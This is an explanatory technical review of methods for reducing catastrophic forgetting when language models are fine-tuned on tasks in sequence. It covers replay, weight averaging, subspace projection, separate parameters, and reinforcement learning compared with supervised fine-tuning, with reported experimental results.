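Replay mixes some examples of earlier tasks into training on a new one, so the gradients from those examples can correct damage as it occurs. Replaying a modest share of the old data can preserve much of what the model learned from it, as replaying a fifth did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies.

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four text-classification tasks in sequence. After the first task, about 10% of the training tokens were replayed from a store of 500 examples from earlier tasks. Accuracy at the end averaged 78.8% over the four tasks. The total token budget stayed the same, so replay left about 10% less training for each new task.

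They compared replay with a method that needs no old data. At intervals during each task, the training program pulls the weights θ back towards a copy, a, saved before the task began:

θ ← βa + (1 − β)θ.

This averaging reached 78.4%, but three runs of each method were too few to distinguish its result from replay's. It took 117.5 seconds instead of 133.0. Using both methods together gave 79.8%.

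The earlier example of two tasks at an angle suggests why averaging works. At 60°, ordinary training on B moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.43). Moving them halfway back avoids 75% of the forgetting and keeps 75% of the improvement on B, because both losses are quadratic. Averaging still reduces performance on the new task, and β sets how much. When the Qwen3 model moved from mathematics to law, raising the overall pull from 0.25 to 0.75 increased its final accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered its accuracy on law from 91.2% to 88.1%.

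Replay did better than averaging in some smaller models. In a 14-billion-parameter model, where training changed only small added matrices, averaging did better by 1.3 percentage points. Both methods used the same number of new examples in that comparison, but replay took longer. On one of the tasks, averaging took 18.5% less time than replay.

Developers can also repair the damage afterwards. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score rose to 66.5 after its own stage but fell to 57.7 by the end. A short second round of mathematics training brought it back to 66.0 and changed the other scores little. But developers can repair an ability this way only if they still have suitable training data and keep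 testing the ability after they stop training it.

A model trained with replay can still score below a model trained on a single domain. Ding and colleagues also tried mixing all four domains from the start and replaying all four, and both resulting models scored lower on mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone.

### Projecting updates away from old tasks

Subspace projection restricts the updates so that they barely affect old inputs. Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into Wx. Before training on the new task, the program runs old examples through the model and records the inputs that reach this matrix. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of their variation. With these directions as the columns of U, it replaces each update ΔW with

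ΔW(I − UUᵀ).

If an old input x lies in the span of the protected directions, then UUᵀx = x, so the update changes the matrix's output by ΔW(x − x) = 0. The update can still change the output for inputs with components outside that span, which is how the model learns the new task.

In the two-task example, protecting task A means that only the second weight can change. At 60°, training on B then reaches (1, 0.58), which solves both tasks. Learning B is slower, though, because its error shrinks sin²φ times as fast at each step, which is 75% of the normal speed at 60° but only 3% at 10°. At 180°, where the tasks contradict each other, projection removes the whole gradient, so the model can't learn B.

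Projection therefore hinders learning a new task when its inputs are similar to those of an earlier one. This could be a serious problem for linear and quadratic functions, whose prompts look alike. Protecting the directions that linear prompts use might leave few directions for learning quadratic functions.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports a test of projection in which Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters, was trained on code and then on mathematics.

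| Method | Code | Mathematics | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.1% | 76.8% | 1.00 |
| Replay of 10% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 1.28 |
| Projection | 74.8% | 75.1% | 1.09 |

These figures are for protecting 20% of the directions. Protecting 40% raised code accuracy to 78.1% but cut mathematics accuracy to 61.4%, and training took 5.8 passes through the data instead of 3.7.

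The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence is poor. Lundstrom-Imanov also reports how much ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5, forgot after fine-tuning on three tasks. But their weights were unavailable, and the paper describes using the companies' interfaces to test fixed snapshots, which could not have forgotten anything. Llama 4 Scout's reported accuracy on code is 35.1% both after training on mathematics and after further training on medical questions, which is an unlikely coincidence. The comparison of methods covers only Llama 4 Scout and doesn't report variation between runs.

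Other studies provide better but less impressive results. Protecting the spectral edge, a related method, reduced forgetting substantially in an image network but only slightly in GPT-2. The Chinese news report *多教师LLM蒸馏新突破* (杨, 2026) describes a projection method from Ant Group for training one model to imitate several specialist models. Adding projection raised average scores on three tasks by 2.54 points for a Qwen2.5 model and 2.09 points for a Llama 3.1 model.

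### Giving families separate parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has separate components that different families could use. In some layers, it replaces the single MLP with several, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it:

output = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x),

where the sum covers the chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. If the router sent linear prompts to some experts and quadratic prompts to others, a block of quadratic functions would leave the linear experts unchanged.

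The families would still share the attention layers and the router itself. Training on quadratic functions could change the router to send linear prompts to the wrong experts, causing forgetting even though the right experts were intact. Lundstrom-Imanov reports large shifts in routing after sequential training and argues that freezing the router would make new tasks harder to learn, but these results come from the same questionable experiments.

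Another option is to give each task its own copy of some layers. Recon, an earlier method, does this for the layers with the most gradient conflict. With five tasks, a copied layer has five times as many parameters, and each copy learns from only one task's data. This may be why Jeong and Yoon's vision transformers overfitted when converted this way. Separate copies also prevent one task family from benefiting from another's data.

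Jeong and Yoon's method keeps the shared weights and changes the tokens, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. At each layer, they find the directions in which the tokens vary most and split each task's gradient into a part within those directions and a part outside them. If the tasks conflict within those directions, each task gets its own scaling and shift of the tokens. If they conflict outside them, each task gets extra tokens of its own. Jeong and Yoon report better performance with few added parameters. The method requires knowing which task each output is for. This is easy when a vision model has one output for depth and another for labelling objects, but a model that must infer the task family from a prompt isn't given this information.

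### Separation by design or by training?

Separate parameters are an advantage only if a model that has them outperforms a dense model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every input. For mixture-of-experts models, "the same size" is ambiguous, because two models can have the same total number of parameters while one uses far more of them, and so more computation, for each token.

In the linear model of common and rare families, with the families at 95% and 5% of the data, a dense network of width 10 uses eight dimensions for the common family and two for the rare one. Reserving five dimensions for each would cut the rare family's loss from 0.39 to 0.18 but raise the common family's from 0.12 to 0.18. The average loss over the training data would rise from 0.13 to 0.18. The dense network's division already gives the lowest average loss, so a fixed division can lower one family's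 loss only by raising the other's. If the families had features in common, a network with separate parts would also have to learn those features twice.

The case for building separation into a network is stronger when task families are trained one after another. Flesch and colleagues' network did not divide its hidden units between tasks on its own during blocked training. Dividing them by hand prevented forgetting, though the network also relied on an explicit cue identifying the task.

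### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Developers can also change how a model learns from its examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers written by a person or another model, while on-policy reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model generates itself.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models with similar accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

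Their explanation is that a new task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 on wrong answers. If training removes the wrong answers and otherwise keeps the model's preferences, the probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. If it uses written answers that all happen to be B, the probability of B approaches 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the original ones π₀:

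KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The divergence is 0.22 for the first solution and 1.20 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct solution with the smallest divergence.

Divergence measured on the new task, with π and π₀ swapped, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, no measure of the size of the weight changes accounted for more than 58%.

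Shenfeld and colleagues ran a more direct test on the small network, which had learned to classify clothing and then trained on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so they could choose the labels that kept divergence as low as possible. With those labels, the network forgot less about clothing under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the answers it trained on.

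Consistent with this account, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma 3 model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. But distance from the original model does not fully explain forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two runs that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance, although their outputs had drifted almost equally far by a different measure.

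### Training on one task after another

Zhu and colleagues also trained their small model on all four subjects, either mixed together or one after another in the order of the columns below. The table gives its final accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Supervised, sequential | 78.2% | 31.1% | 14.3% | 9.0% |
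| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 15.7% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement, sequential | 86.6% | 49.3% | 17.3% | 43.0% |

Sequential supervised training hurt logic the most. Logic was trained last, so forgetting cannot be the reason. Supervised training on logic alone had raised accuracy to 35%, so the earlier stages seem to have made logic harder to learn. Similarly, Bhasin and colleagues' blocked model failed on the cubic functions it had just trained on.

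Zhu and colleagues' explanation starts with how reinforcement learning weighs answers. For each question, the model generates G answers. The advantage A_k of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If S_k is the gradient of the log-probability of answer k and S̄ is the average of these gradients, the advantages sum to zero and

(1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (S_k − S̄).

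In reinforcement learning, whatever the gradients of all the answers to a question have in common cancels, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps it. The limit on the inner product between two tasks' gradients therefore depends on the length of the gradients for supervised fine-tuning, but for reinforcement learning it depends only on how much they vary between answers to the same question.

A smaller upper bound on interference does not prove that there is less interference, since even two large gradients can be orthogonal. The experiment also changed more than the training method, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate more than three times as high and different data for mathematics and code.

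Zhu and colleagues also say that tasks coexist partly because the updates are sparse. Shenfeld and colleagues traced similar sparsity to rounding, because the number format they used for the weights was too coarse to record very small changes. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but performance stayed the same, so sparsity is unlikely to explain the benefit.

Combining separately trained models provides better evidence that the updates are separable. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks, then added all four weight changes to the original model. The combined model kept about 94% of the separate copies' performance. Leaving out the science update lowered science accuracy by 10.5 points but changed the other scores by 0.1 on average. When the weight changes came from supervised fine-tuning instead, the combined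 model did worse than the original on every test.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they merged pairs of Llama 3.1 models in *Enough is as good as a feast*. With one merging method, models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.1% of their performance on average, compared with 19% for supervised models. With plain averaging, the losses were closer, at 17% and 22%. Moving a supervised model's weights towards those of a model trained on another task did much more harm than a random change of the same size, so the direction of the change mattered. But supervised training on mathematics changed the weights about eight times as much as reinforcement learning did. The smaller losses after reinforcement learning may therefore come from smaller weight changes rather than less harmful directions.

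Ren and colleagues think that learning from wrong answers as well as right ones also helps a model retain old abilities. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on chemistry questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers retained them about as well as one that also learned from its wrong answers.

### What happens to the circuits?

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on science questions. They found that the circuit responsible for its answers to chemistry questions contained 297 attention heads, just over half of the total. About 52% of these heads remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and about 68% after reinforcement learning.

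Such large circuits overlap substantially by chance. Random sets of the same sizes would have contained about 46% and 51% of the original heads, so the supervised model's circuit overlapped with the original little more than a random one would. The comparison was also unusual because reinforcement learning began from the supervised model. If supervised fine-tuning had already disrupted the circuit, reinforcement learning must have restored part of it rather than just preserved it. And because the circuits were for chemistry, they don't show whether the heads behind the old abilities survived.

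Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less even though its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the old tasks, was larger. This does not necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose earlier prediction concerned divergence on the new task.

Supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster than reinforcement learning, which also needs many answers to each question (64 in this experiment and 16 in Zhu and colleagues') and a reliable way to score them. If all the answers to a question are wrong, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning is therefore poorly suited to teaching a task family that the model cannot yet do at all.

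### Forgetting less without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, later stages erased all the model's gains from its mathematics stage, even though the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles across the whole model. Within individual layers and modules, they found both conflict and agreement between them. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also describes conflict between chat and mathematics that varies from module to module. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that how one domain affects another depends on training order.

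Supervised fine-tuning can cause much less forgetting than these comparisons suggest. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. A Qwen2.5 model trained this way to use tools scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, about one question in a test of 97, but retained 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. When they trained a Llama 3.1 model on general-knowledge questions, one supervised version matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting.

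*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the opposite, that training with a low learning rate reduced forgetting but never matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning, even with more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings. Batch size might explain part of the disagreement, since smaller batches give a model more updates per pass, which helps when each update is small. The best choice may also depend on the task, because a model that needs to change a lot has less to gain from small updates.

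Finding good settings takes extra work because developers have to train several versions and test each one on old abilities as well as the new task. Joshi and colleagues reduced the testing by checking only a small subset of the old abilities. They found that an on-policy alternative to supervised fine-tuning was less sensitive to the settings, but it could also cause a lot of forgetting when they chose the version with the highest score on the new task.
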